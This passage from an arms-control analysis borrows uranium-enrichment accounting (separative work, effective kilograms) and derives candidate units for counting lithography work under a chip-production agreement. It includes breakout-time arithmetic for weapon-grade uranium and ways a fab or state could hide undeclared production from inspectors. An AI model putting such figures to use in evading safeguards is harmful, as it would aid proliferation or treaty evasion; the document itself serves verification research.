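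The unit also suits some technologies better than others. Its inventors had in mind gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium in thousands of tiny steps. SIPRI calls the concept "essentially meaningless" for a process that did all the enrichment in one large step. It is also not very relevant to chemical exchange, which uses most of its energy outside the cascade. People still use the unit for these processes because the industry needs a common measure.

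The SWU works well enough that buyers of reactor fuel pay for enrichment by the unit. A customer contracts for a number of SWU a year and chooses the combination of product and tails, within the plant's limits. The operator doesn't mind which combination the customer picks, as long as the plant runs at full capacity.

### The work in one significant quantity

One significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, is 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 percent. Suppose the plant starts from natural uranium at 0.711 percent and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails. The mass balance gives

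*F* / *P* = (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.2

so the plant needs about 6,062 kg of feed and leaves 6,035 kg of tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed.

| Stream | Uranium | Value per kg | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, 90% | 27.8 kg | 1.758 | + 49 |
| Tails, 0.3% | 6,035 kg | 5.771 | + 34,828 |
| Feed, 0.711% | 6,062 kg | 4.869 | − 29,518 |
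| Separative work | | | about 5,360 SWU |

Barzashka and Oelrich get the same 5,360 SWU. The 27.8 kg of weapon-grade uranium directly contributes less than 1 percent of that total. Almost all of it comes from depleting six tonnes of uranium from 0.711 to 0.3 percent U-235.

The separative work needed for one significant quantity therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly the operator strips the tails. At 0.2 percent tails, it takes 6,315 SWU and 4.9 tonnes of natural uranium. At 0.4 percent, it takes 4,734 SWU but 8.0 tonnes of uranium. Commercial operators choose the level that minimizes cost, stripping further when uranium is expensive and less when separative work is. A state in a hurry with plenty of uranium would strip less. SIPRI calculates that its 1,000-tonne plant could make 5.9 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium a year at 0.4 percent tails, a third more than the 4.4 tonnes it could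 make with the same machines at 0.2 percent.

### Starting from enriched uranium

If the state instead starts from reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent, with tails still at 0.3 percent, the ratio *F*/*P* falls to 19.1, and the plant needs 530 kg of feed and 1,543 SWU. Making that feed from natural uranium already took 3,816 SWU. The two stages total 5,359 SWU, the same as the direct route apart from rounding, and 71 percent of that work was done before any step that looked like weapon production.

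Holdren runs the same check for uranium at 93 percent. He finds that the first stage takes 143.6 SWU per kilogram and the second takes 58.0, compared with 202 for the direct route. Again, 71 percent of the work goes into making the reactor fuel. The next table extends the calculation to other starting points for one significant quantity, with 0.3 percent tails throughout. The last column assumes a plant of 60,000 SWU a year, the lower end of the range Holdren gives for Iran's total capacity before the American strikes of June 2025.

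| Feed | Uranium needed | Work still to do | Share already done | Time at 60,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 6,062 kg | 5,360 SWU | none | 33 days |
| 5% | 530 kg | 1,543 SWU | 71% | 9 days |
| 20% | 126 kg | 513 SWU | 90% | 3 days |
| 60% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 98% | 18 hours |

Enriching uranium to 5 percent takes most of the separative work needed to reach 90 percent, even though 5 seems a long way from 90. Most of the work goes into removing uranium-238, and nine-tenths of the original material is already gone by the time the product reaches 5 percent.

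A stock of enriched uranium can thus matter more than the number of machines. Holdren considers a case in which Iran has about 1 percent of its former centrifuges left, with a capacity of 1,000 SWU a year. Starting from natural uranium, it would need more than five years to produce one significant quantity. Starting from a quarter of its earlier 440 kg stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, it could make about 70 kg of 93 percent enriched uranium in four and a half months, which Holdren considers enough for three weapons.

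A state with enriched feed to spare can also leave more uranium-235 in the tails. Barzashka and Oelrich consider a plant with a capacity of 109,000 SWU a year, just enough to fuel one reactor. It could produce material for 20 bombs a year from natural uranium, or from reactor fuel enriched to 3.3 percent, for 52 with tails of 0.3 percent and 85 with tails of 1.2 percent. Barzashka and Oelrich assume that the supply of reactor fuel is no constraint, but the 85 bombs would use up about 100 tonnes of it, more than three and a half years of the plant's own output.

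### From capacity to time

Dividing the separative work needed for one significant quantity by a plant's yearly capacity gives the production time, the *A*/*r* in the formula. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026), Urenco's large commercial plant at Almelo in the Netherlands had a capacity of 5,100 tonnes of separative work (5.1 million SWU) a year in 2025. That is enough in principle to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium every nine hours.

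Small disagreements about capacity become large when converted to significant quantities. The panel's *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026) puts Urenco's American plant at 4,900 tonnes a year as of 2023, while the post published three months later puts it at 4,650 tonnes, rising to 5,000. The 250-tonne difference corresponds to 47 significant quantities a year.

The plant at Almelo could not actually make a bomb's worth of uranium in nine hours, because the quotient leaves out several delays. After a change of feed, a cascade takes time to settle before the product reaches its new enrichment. In Glaser's simulations of a cascade of 164 P-1 machines, settling takes 24 to 48 hours, and a second round of enrichment to weapons grade needs about four days. These delays hardly matter when the quotient is several months, but they make up most of the actual time when it is nine hours.

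The separative work needed to make weapons-grade uranium also depends on how the machines are connected. Glaser compares two ways for a state to break out, meaning to drop its commitments and make weapons-grade uranium as fast as possible. It can reconnect its cascades into a chain designed for high enrichment, or it can keep the existing piping and run the same material through in batches. Starting from natural uranium, the reconnected plant needs 165 SWU per kilogram. Batch recycling needs 387 because each batch leaves a lot of enriched uranium in the tails. With 6,000 P-1 machines, or 15,000 SWU a year, one significant quantity would take a little under four months by the first method and between eight and nine months by the second.

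When the feed is 3.5 percent enriched uranium, batch recycling becomes the option that needs less separative work. It takes 45 SWU per kilogram of product, compared with 53.6 for the reconnected plant, provided the state can spare 90 kg of feed per kilogram of product instead of 32 kg. Glaser concludes that reconnecting the cascades is not necessarily the main worry once a state has enriched feed. Batch recycling is a problem for inspectors because it requires no new pipework that they could notice.

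The machines may also perform below their rating. *Another Dirac* (2010) puts the theoretical limit for the type of centrifuge Iran was using at about 5 SWU a year and its real output at half that, at best. Glaser's model gives 2.5 SWU for the P-1, but Holdren estimates 0.8 to 1 SWU for the oldest generation in Iran, which is the same type. Multiplying the number of machines by Glaser's rating would therefore overestimate such a plant's capacity by a factor of about three. Overestimating is the safer mistake for a verifier, but it still distorts the schedule.

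Finally, the quotient covers only the time needed to produce enriched uranium hexafluoride. The state still has to turn the gas into metal and build the weapon, which takes between a month and a year by estimates that Holdren considers respectable. This time is *c* in the formula. At Almelo's scale, *c* is nearly all of *t*, so doubling the plant's capacity would save less than five hours. The production time is still useful to inspectors, who have to find a diversion before the material leaves the plant, and it helps explain why they want unannounced access to centrifuge halls.

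### The effective kilogram

Separative work rates machines and the processing of uranium, but it gives no way to add uranium to plutonium. The effective kilogram does. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements, sets a weight for each material:

| Material | Effective kilograms per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 |
| Uranium at 1% or more | the enrichment squared |
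| Uranium between 0.5% and 1% | 0.0001 |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5% or less, and thorium | 0.00005 |

A laboratory with 2 kg of plutonium and 10 kg of uranium enriched to 50 percent has 2 + 10 × 0.5², or 4.5 effective kilograms.

That total limits routine inspections. The IAEA may make at most one a year at a site whose stock or yearly throughput, whichever is greater, is no more than five effective kilograms. Above five, the agreement limits inspectors' working days to 50 a year for each reactor or sealed store. For other plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, the limit is at least 450 days a year. States must also notify the IAEA before they export more than one effective kilogram. The rule adds up smaller consignments to the same country over three months, so that states can't avoid notification by splitting a shipment.

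Squaring the enrichment sensibly makes concentrated uranium count for more than its uranium-235 content, but the square doesn't come from any physical process. The weight given to each kilogram also doubles when enrichment passes 0.5 percent. Effective kilograms track enrichment work badly. The natural uranium needed for one significant quantity counts as 0.6 effective kilograms. At 5 percent enrichment, after 71 percent of the work, it counts as 1.3, and the finished 27.8 kg at 90 percent counts as 22.5.

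This roughness does little harm when deciding how many days an inspector may spend at a site. The IAEA keeps it out of the material accounts, where states must record uranium, thorium and plutonium separately. A chip agreement could likewise require raw counts of wafers and machine time in the accounts and use a weighted total to set the inspection effort.

### What a lithography unit would need

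A unit for scanners would first have to be additive, so that inspectors could sum the ratings of different machines and count the work on a half-finished wafer toward the finished one. This requirement is easy to meet because any tally of operations is additive, just as the values of the intermediate streams in a cascade cancel whichever value function is used.

It is harder to make a lithography unit independent of the product. A centrifuge counts for the same amount of separative work per hour whatever the enrichment of the gas it holds. A scanner would have to count for the same amount of work per hour whether it prints phone processors or AI chips. Otherwise, a fab could change its apparent capacity by taking different orders.

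The unit would also need a fixed rule that inspectors can use to convert capacity into significant quantities of chips. One significant quantity of uranium can take 126 SWU or 6,315, but inspectors can calculate the amount from three fractions that they measure or assume, using a formula that hasn't changed since the 1940s. For chips, the amount would depend on die size, the number of passes per wafer and the yield, all of which change from one design to the next.

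A fab should be easier to monitor than an enrichment plant in one respect. Uranium enriched for a reactor can be enriched further for a bomb, and all the separative work already done on it counts toward the bomb. But a wafer half printed with phone processors can't be turned into a wafer of AI accelerators, so the work already done on it doesn't help a cheater. Inspectors would still need a way to tell which design is on the wafer.

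## Counting lithography work in exposures, wafer passes and scanner-months

Inspectors could measure a scanner's work in field exposures, wafer passes or scanner-months. All three are additive, but they differ in how much the result depends on what the fab is printing.

### Definitions and formulas

A field exposure counts as one whatever the size of the rectangle, and a wafer pass counts as one however many rectangles the scanner exposes. A *scanner-month* is the output of one scanner of a stated type in one month, at a stated throughput and uptime. Two formulas connect them:

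field exposures = wafer passes × fields per wafer

wafer passes per month = wafers per hour × uptime × hours per month

An average month has 730 hours. A scanner that handles 100 wafers an hour and is up 80 percent of the time makes 58,400 passes a month. At 96 fields per wafer, that comes to 5.6 million exposures.

The industry usually says "wafers per hour" to mean passes per hour. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel says that a leading-edge 3 nm wafer has about 70 lithography layers, 20 of them printed with EUV. One such wafer therefore adds 20 to the fab's count of "wafers" exposed on EUV machines.

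The figure of 96 fields comes from the conditions under which ASML rates its scanners. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400B*, a product page for an older EUV model, specifies 96 shots of 26 by 33 mm each. Together the shots cover about 17 percent more area than a 300 mm wafer, so some must extend past the edge and can't produce a full-size die. The number of exposures therefore doesn't equal the number of possible AI chips, even when each chip fills a whole field.

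### Rated speeds

ASML's ratings hold at a stated dose, the light energy that reaches each square centimeter of resist, in millijoules (mJ/cm²). These are the latest models of the three kinds of scanner that matter here:

| Model | Type | Rated wafers per hour | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3800E | Standard EUV (NA 0.33) | 220, or 230 with the 2026 upgrade | 30 mJ/cm² |
| EXE:5200B | High-aperture EUV (NA 0.55) | 175, or 135 with stitching | 50 mJ/cm² |
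| NXT:2150i | Immersion DUV (NA 1.35) | about 310 | Not stated |

Van Gerven's *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* gives the 220 figure, and Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* reports the upgrade to 230. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* lists both speeds for the high-aperture machine. The lower speed applies when the scanner has to join two exposures into one large pattern, and TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM* (2026) reports that the machine reached it in acceptance testing. For the immersion scanner, ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i* gives the speed only as 5 percent above the previous model's, which Tom's Hardware puts at 295 wafers an hour.

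The two EUV ratings are not directly comparable, because the high-aperture machine has to deliver two-thirds more light per square centimeter. Both also assume favorable conditions. *EUV Industrialization*, a set of ASML conference slides (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), gives the 220 wafers an hour as the rate for a machine with a clean collector, the mirror that gathers light from the source.

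### What slows a scanner down

Dose has a large effect. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C* rates one older machine at 170 wafers an hour with a dose of 20 mJ/cm² and at 135 with 30. The time per wafer is 21.2 seconds in the first case and 26.7 in the second, so the extra 10 mJ/cm² costs 5.5 seconds. If exposure time rises in proportion to dose, then

seconds per wafer ≈ 10.2 + 0.55 × dose

The fixed 10 seconds cover everything except exposure, such as moving from field to field and swapping wafers. At 60 mJ/cm², the same machine would process about 83 wafers an hour, roughly half its rating at 20 mJ/cm². The result is approximate because ASML states both ratings as minimums.

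The fab chooses the dose when it chooses a resist and a process. A more sensitive resist needs less light, but the pattern then depends on fewer photons, and random variation in where they land causes more defects. The problem is worse for EUV than for DUV because an EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as one at 193 nm, so the same dose contains about a fourteenth as many photons.

The scanner also loses light on the way to the wafer. Tin from the EUV source gradually dirties the collector. Many fabs protect the mask from dust with a thin membrane called a pellicle, and because an EUV mask is a mirror, the light crosses the membrane twice. In 2018 CDRinfo reported that a pellicle transmitting 83 percent of the light cut an ASML test machine's throughput from 125 to 100 wafers an hour. Tom's Hardware reports that the current type transmits over 90 percent and carbon nanotube versions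 up to 97 percent.

Some of a scanner's lost time comes from changing masks. Each layer of each product needs its own mask, so the scanner has to stop when it switches between layers. A fab can avoid many of these changes by giving each machine one layer, but then a breakdown holds up the whole line. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*, reduced overhead times let an immersion scanner process an extra 400 to 500 wafers a day.

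The wafer pass only partly meets the test of product independence, because the same machine makes fewer passes per hour on a layer that needs a high dose. Counts of finished wafers or chips depend more on the product, since they also vary with the layer count and the yield.

### What counts as uptime

SEMI, the trade association that sets standards for chipmaking equipment, defines uptime in a standard known as E10. It sorts a machine's hours into six states:

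| State | Typical activity | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | Exposing product wafers, including repeats after an error | Uptime |
| Standby | Ready to work, but waiting for wafers or staff | Uptime |
| Engineering | Running experiments and process tests | Uptime |
| Scheduled downtime | Planned maintenance | Downtime |
| Unscheduled downtime | Repairs | Downtime |
| Non-scheduled | Unworked shifts, installation, major upgrades | Left out |

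The uptime percentage is the time spent in the first three states divided by the time spent in the first five. A scanner can therefore have 90 percent uptime and spend half of that uptime waiting. SEMI's companion standard, E79, measures overall efficiency by also accounting for the share of uptime spent producing, the machine's speed relative to its theoretical speed, and the share of output that is good.

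Leaving quality aside, a fuller version of the earlier formula would be

passes per month = rated speed × hours × uptime × share of uptime spent exposing × actual speed as a share of rated speed

The short formula is correct only if its "wafers per hour" is an average over all the uptime, waiting included.

Published uptime figures aren't always calculated the same way. Cutress (2019), in *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*, reported that ASML put average uptime for its EUV machines at about 75 percent in 2019, or 85 percent for customers who skipped most of the updates. Newer machines had a modular design that cut the time to replace a defective mirror from 48 hours to between 8 and 10. Immersion scanners are more dependable, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* gives their worldwide average uptime as above 97 percent. High-aperture EUV uptime was 80 percent in early 2026, according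 to an AI-generated summary of ASML's earnings call posted by 業績會第一現場 (2026), in *阿斯麥2026Q1業績直播*.

### What scanners actually produce

Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, assumes roughly 75 wafers an hour for an EUV scanner that is up about 90 percent of the time. That is a third of the NXE:3800E's rated throughput. Patel doesn't explain where the 75 comes from, and says he is ignoring throughput improvements between models for simplicity.

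A high dose alone is unlikely to explain the gap on the newest machines. At 220 wafers an hour, the NXE:3800E spends 16.4 seconds on each wafer, and at 75 an hour it would spend 48. Even if all 16.4 seconds were exposure time, slowing the machine that much would take a dose of 88 mJ/cm², and any fixed overhead would raise the required dose further. The figure of 75 an hour makes more sense as an average over old and new machines that also includes waiting.

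Maas and colleagues provide a way to check it. The total number of wafers exposed on ASML's EUV machines rose from 59 million at the end of 2021 to 111 million at the end of 2022, while the total number of machines shipped grew from 127 to 181. This works out to about 29,000 passes per machine per month. The true average for working machines was somewhat higher, because a shipped scanner takes months to install. The same calculation gives only about 23,000 for the first quarter of 2023. The likely reasons for the drop are weaker demand for chips and machines still awaiting installation, since scanners don't become a fifth slower in a few months.

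In 2022, 51 machines did much better, each exposing more than 500,000 wafers, or about 41,700 a month. The best single day on an NXE:3600D produced just over 3,000 wafers. That is an average of about 125 an hour, or 78 percent of ASML's rating of 160 for that model.

| Basis | Wafer passes per machine per month |
|---|---|
| NXE:3800E at 220 an hour, never down | 160,600 |
| The same machine at 90% uptime | 144,500 |
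| NXE:3600D repeating its record day all month | 91,000 |
| Patel's working figure | 49,300 |
| Machine exposing 500,000 wafers a year | 41,700 |
| Average per shipped machine, 2022 | 29,000 |

Patel's figure is about 70 percent above the 2022 average, but only 18 percent above a level that roughly a third of the machines exceeded that year. Several years of faster models have followed, so the figure is plausible for a well-used scanner in 2026, and perhaps a little low.

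Immersion scanners fall short of their ratings by a similar margin, even on good days. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* reports that the latest ones can run more than 6,000 wafers a day, or 250 an hour, which is about 80 percent of the NXT:2150i's calculated rating. Both this figure and the EUV record come from the manufacturer and describe unusually good performance, so a typical fab's output will be lower.

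### Testing an estimate from one purchase order

Chen (2026), in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, estimates a much lower speed than Patel does, working indirectly from a purchase order. In March 2026 the South Korean memory maker SK hynix disclosed an order for nearly 12 trillion won (about $8 billion) of EUV scanners. Chen estimates that the order covers about 40 machines and assumes that half of them will serve a planned expansion of 100,000 wafers a month, with five EUV layers per wafer.

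The expansion needs 500,000 passes a month (100,000 wafers × 5 passes each). Each of the 20 machines would have to make 25,000 passes a month, or 833 a day. At 80 percent uptime, that is 43 wafers an hour. With only 15 machines, it would be 58. Chen reasons that SK hynix would not have bought 20 machines if 15 were enough, so the real speed must be below 58 wafers an hour, and Chen puts it below about 50.

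The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on how many machines the order includes and how many of them serve this expansion. Tom's Hardware reports roughly 30 systems over two years. At its price of about $180 million for an NXE:3800E, 30 machines would cost $5.4 billion, so either the order includes something else or the price is higher. Patel's $1.2 billion for three and a half machines implies about $340 million each, and at that price SK hynix would get only 23.

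| Machines in the order | Half of them | Passes per machine per month | Wafers per hour at 80% uptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (Chen) | 20 | 25,000 | 43 |
| 30 (Tom's Hardware) | 15 | 33,300 | 58 |
| 23 (from Patel's price) | 11.5 | 43,500 | 75 |

With Patel's price, Chen's method gives Patel's speed. The agreement is a coincidence, but it shows how little the order reveals about throughput.

The share of one half is also a guess. If only ten of the 40 machines serve the expansion, the speed doubles to 87. SK hynix had good reasons to order early, before it needed all the machines. In July 2026 ASML's managers said that their standard EUV capacity for 2027 was almost fully booked and that memory makers were planning several very large fabs, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Newer generations of memory also need more EUV layers, so some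 of the machines may be for products not yet in production.

Chen offers two physical explanations for the low figure. One possibility is very high doses, though on an NXE:3800E they would have to be even higher than the 88 mJ/cm² calculated for Patel's speed. The other is that the machines are up only 20 percent of the time or less, perhaps because of periodic cleaning, but such low uptime doesn't fit the earlier record. A machine that exposed 500,000 wafers in 2022 averaged 57 per hour over the year, which would require a model rated at 160 wafers per hour to run at full speed for 36 percent of the year. ASML's average uptime was already 75 percent in 2019.

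Still, Chen's 25,000 passes a month is not far from the 2022 average of 29,000 per shipped machine, so it could be roughly right as an estimate of what a new scanner contributes in its first year or two. It is weak evidence of the scanner's maximum throughput, which an inspector needs to estimate how much a fab could secretly make. The two figures could easily differ by a factor of three.

### A reference scanner

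The later calculations need one fixed scanner-month, and Patel's working figure is a reasonable basis for it:

75 wafers per hour × 0.9 × 730 hours = 49,275, or about 49,300 wafer passes a month

The reference scanner represents a standard EUV machine in steady commercial use in 2026. It makes about 4.7 million field exposures a month, at 96 fields per wafer.

An NXE:3800E with the same uptime as the reference scanner could make 144,500 passes a month at its rated speed and dose, nearly three times as many. In the formula *t* = *A*/*r* + *c*, using the higher rate would cut the production time *A*/*r* to about a third. The reference scanner is therefore suitable for estimating normal output, but an inspector estimating the worst case should use the rated speed at the lowest dose that still prints a working chip.

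The choice matters most where the gap between the reference and the rating is waiting time. A fab whose scanners sit idle for lack of wafers could use those hours to expose undeclared wafers. If high doses slow the scanners instead, there is much less room for hidden production because the machines are already busy. Inspectors would therefore want records of dose and machine state as well as the monthly total.

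### Half-size fields and larger masks

The high-aperture machines make it harder to choose a unit because each exposure covers a smaller area. Their optics shrink the pattern more in one direction than in the other, so a standard 6-inch mask produces a field of 26 by 16.5 mm, about half the usual size. According to TNW's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks*, processors from Nvidia and Google already measure about 800 square millimeters. A high-aperture scanner has to print each of these in two halves and stitch them together, which takes time and creates a seam where defects are more likely.

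Suppose that a wafer needs twice as many half-size fields as full-size ones, 192 instead of 96. The hourly output of the two EUV machines at their ratings is then:

| Machine | Passes | Field exposures | Exposures in full-field equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3800E | 220 | 21,120 | 21,120 |
| EXE:5200B, no stitching | 175 | 33,600 | 16,800 |
| EXE:5200B, with stitching | 135 | 25,920 | 12,960 |

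The high-aperture machine does 59 percent more work than the standard one when measured in raw exposures, but 20 percent less when measured in wafer passes. Neither measure accounts for the finer features it can print, which can remove the need to split a layer over several passes.

The size of the field is due to change again. On 8 September 2026, ASML (2026) announced an initiative with TSMC to move the industry to 12-inch masks for high-aperture EUV. They aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and machines ready for advanced production by 2033. TSMC plans to start using high-aperture EUV in mass production in 2030, with the present 6-inch masks. Intel supports a 6-by-12-inch mask, according to a joint statement with ASML the same day (ASML, 2026), and ASML says Samsung will also join the initiative.

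A mask twice as long would restore the full-size field and remove the need for stitching. TNW quotes ASML's technology chief, Marco Pieters, as expecting a 40 percent gain in productivity if the industry succeeds. That would raise the rated throughput from 175 wafers an hour to 245. But each wafer would again have 96 fields instead of 192, so exposures would fall from 33,600 an hour to 23,520. If an agreement set its limits in raw exposures, a fab could install the new masks, raise its output by 40 percent and appear to have reduced its activity by 30 percent.

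Counting exposures by area avoids this. If a half-size field counts as half an exposure, the output rises from 16,800 to 23,520, the same 40 percent increase as in wafer passes. Any agreement that uses exposures should therefore define a standard field of 26 by 33 mm and convert other field sizes to it.

### Field exposures as a unit

Exposures are the most detailed record of what a scanner did, and its control computer can log them automatically. They are especially useful for telling test wafers from product wafers. An engineer checking the focus may expose only a dozen fields on a wafer, or the whole wafer at many settings. In a count of passes, either wafer looks the same as one full of AI chips.

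Fabs would be reluctant to share detailed logs that reveal how they set up their processes, and inspectors would have to trust data from a computer that the operator controls. A count of exposures also doesn't show what was on the mask. Ninety-six exposures of a phone processor and 96 of an accelerator are the same amount of work, so the count is useful for rating capacity but not for identifying a forbidden product.

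### Wafer passes as a unit

Passes fit material accounts better because inspectors can see and count wafers. If the records show 1,000 wafers with 20 EUV layers each, those wafers should have made at least 20,000 passes through the EUV scanners, and any extra passes need an explanation.

Extra passes usually have legitimate explanations. When a pattern comes out misaligned, the fab can strip off the resist, apply a new coat and expose the layer again. This rework adds a pass without adding a wafer. Test wafers add passes without adding product, and there can be many of them when a technology is new. For Intel's work with high-aperture EUV, the joint statement from ASML and Intel gives a total of more than a million wafers, which includes machine testing and research as well as volume production.

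An operator could therefore hide undeclared production by recording it as rework or testing. If it reports 3 percent of the reference scanner's passes as rework when the true share is 1 percent (both figures are hypothetical), it can use 986 passes a month for undeclared production. Inspectors could ask to see the test wafers and compare the rework rate with the rates for similar layers elsewhere.

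Exposure logs provide another check. Suppose the reference scanner's operator declares 49,300 passes of 96 fields each, but the log contains 4.9 million standard exposures. The declared passes account for only 4.73 million of them, and the rest would be enough for about 1,740 more wafer passes.

### Scanner-months as a unit

Counting scanners requires the least access. A modern EUV machine is enormous and takes months to install, and the manufacturer knows where it shipped each one. The count doesn't depend on the product, since a month of machine time is the same whether the fab prints phone chips or accelerators. In this respect, counting scanners resembles measuring SWU capacity more closely than counting passes or exposures does.

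From outside a fab, inspectors can count the machines present for a month, but the output of a scanner-month depends on the machines' stated speed, which can change while their number stays the same. The NXE:3800E began shipping in 2024 at 195 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2025* (2025) describes a large number of upgrades to 220 at customers' sites, and the latest upgrade brings the machine to 230. A fab that upgraded 20 of these machines from 195 to 230 would gain as much capacity as by buying three or four more, but an inspector would still count 20.

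Demand for these upgrades is strong because they add output sooner than new machines can. According to the July call, ASML's service and upgrade business was expected to grow more than 30 percent in 2026, and according to StatementDog's summary, the upgrades cover all EUV and immersion models. Faster models are also coming. MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) lists a specification of 260 wafers an hour for the NXE:3800F and about 330 by 2031 with a more powerful light source. Any reference scanner therefore needs a date and an update procedure, as a chip threshold does.

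Tom's Hardware reports that export controls on servicing ASML machines in China already forbid upgrades that raise throughput by more than 1 percent. An agreement on chip production could require both the manufacturer and the fab to notify inspectors of every upgrade that makes a machine faster, and the inspectors would then adjust the machine's rating. An NXE:3800E that goes from 195 to 230 wafers per hour at the same dose would count for 1.18 times as many scanner-months as before.

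Idle time creates the opposite problem, because a scanner that is switched off still counts as capacity but produces nothing. This is acceptable for a ceiling, and SWU capacity also includes idle centrifuge halls, since they could start up again. But a state with many idle scanners would look more threatening than it is, and might want to seal some of them so that inspectors could exclude them from the count.

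The accounts would work best in wafer passes, with scanner-months used to plan inspections. The recorded passes would have to be consistent with the number of wafers and a sample of the exposure logs, and the scanners' rated capacity would show how many passes could be missing if the records were false. The accounts should list EUV and DUV passes separately. A DUV immersion scanner rated at 310 wafers an hour makes more passes than any EUV machine, but it may need several passes to print what EUV prints in one.

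## A common unit for EUV and DUV scanners

Published process descriptions imply that one EUV pass replaces two to almost five DUV passes, depending on the layer and the chip. A state without EUV scanners can largely compensate by using more DUV machine time, so inspectors who want a single capacity figure for a mixed fleet need a conversion rate between EUV and DUV passes. The rate varies because fabs have several ways to print lines finer than a DUV scanner can resolve, and some need very few extra exposures.

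### Double and quadruple patterning

A pattern's pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. An immersion scanner with a resolution of 38 nm can print a pitch of about 76 nm in one exposure. TSMC's original 7 nm process used only DUV. According to the design rules on WikiChip, it used a single exposure for metal layers at a 76 nm pitch, double patterning for the five finest metal layers at 40 nm, and quadruple patterning at 30 nm for the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors.

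One way to get below 76 nm is to repeat the exposure, a method called litho-etch-litho-etch. The fab prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer with fresh resist, changes the mask, and prints the missing lines in the gaps. The wafer goes through the full lithography cycle twice, and each cycle can involve dozens of steps (Patel, Cozma and Ahmad, *EUV Requirements Halved?*, 2023). A third or fourth round packs the lines more tightly, and each adds another pass.

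Self-aligned double patterning gets twice as many lines from a single exposure:

1. The scanner prints widely spaced lines, and the fab etches them into a temporary material, the core.
2. The fab deposits an even film over everything, including the sides of the core lines.
3. It etches straight down until the film remains only on those sides, as thin walls called spacers.
4. It removes the core, which leaves two spacers where each core line stood.
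5. It etches the pattern of the spacers into the material below.

For quadruple patterning, the fab repeats steps 2 to 4, using the spacers as the new core. Each printed line becomes four, so a pitch of 80 nm becomes 20 nm, still with one exposure.

However, spacers form long unbroken lines, and a circuit needs wires that stop and start. The fab has to expose the wafer again with cut masks, which mark where to break the lines. The finer the pitch, the more cut masks it needs, because the scanner can't print the breaks close enough together in one exposure. *Application-Specific Lithography* (Chen, 2024) describes a metal layer at a 38 nm pitch that takes one exposure for the lines and two for the cuts. For quadruple patterning, *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by the lithography blogger chentfred, counts up to five masks, one for the core and four for the cuts. *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class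 Patterning Technique*, also by chentfred, describes a Chinese toolmaker's patented technique that needs only three masks at a 28 nm pitch if designers keep the line breaks far enough apart.

A metal layer that the Belgian research center imec studied shows what this does to an exchange rate. imec's *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* compares three ways to print it at a pitch of 32 nm:

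| Method | DUV passes | EUV passes |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruple patterning, three DUV masks for the breaks | 4 | 0 |
| Quadruple patterning, one EUV mask for the breaks | 1 | 1 |
| One direct EUV exposure | 0 | 1 |

An EUV pass replaces three DUV passes when a fab switches from the all-DUV method to the mixed one, and four when it switches from the all-DUV method to direct exposure.

### Passes for two chips

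Jones (2018), in *The Impact of EUV on the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, estimates mask counts for both routes at 7 nm and 5 nm, which are trade names for chip generations, not measurements of any part. Jones ran the consultancy IC Knowledge and made the estimates before EUV entered mass production. Each mask means one scanner pass if the fab does no rework.

The DUV-only 7 nm process takes 83 passes. Five of its layers contain contacts and vias, the tiny vertical connections between wiring levels. Each of these layers needs three DUV passes but only one EUV pass, so 5 EUV passes replace 15 DUV passes. In a later version of the process, 9 EUV passes replace 23 DUV passes. The 4 additional EUV passes print fine metal layers and replace 8 DUV passes, so each replaces only two.

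At 5 nm, Jones has 111 masks without EUV and 70 with it, including 11 or 12 EUV layers. The table uses 12.

| | 7 nm-class chip | 5 nm-class chip |
|---|---|---|
| Critical layers that move to EUV | 9 | 12 |
| DUV passes needed to print those layers | 23 | 53 |
| DUV passes for all other layers | 60 | 58 |
| Total passes, DUV-only route | 83 | 111 |
| Total passes, EUV route | 69 | 70 |
| DUV passes that one EUV pass replaces | 2.6 | 4.4 |

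Other counts differ from the 7 nm column. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* cites ASML's figure of 34 immersion steps against 9 EUV steps, or about 3.8 immersion steps per EUV step. TSMC's first EUV process, N7+, used EUV on only four layers, according to WikiChip.

The 5 nm column agrees better with what TSMC disclosed in 2019. SemiWiki, a chip-industry website, reported that TSMC's process had more than 10 EUV layers, each replacing more than three immersion layers according to the talk, or more than four according to the paper. The same article estimates 70 masks in total, about 15 of them EUV. If each of those 15 replaced three or four DUV passes, a DUV-only version would take 100 to 115 passes, which is consistent with Jones's 111.

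All these rates come from layers where EUV has a large advantage. An Intel lithography manager told Semiconductor Engineering that EUV had to replace at least three DUV masks, plus some other process steps, to be cost-effective. Fabs print coarse layers with DUV, and on those layers an EUV pass would replace only one DUV pass. An average over the layers that fabs choose for EUV therefore overstates an EUV scanner's value on the other layers.

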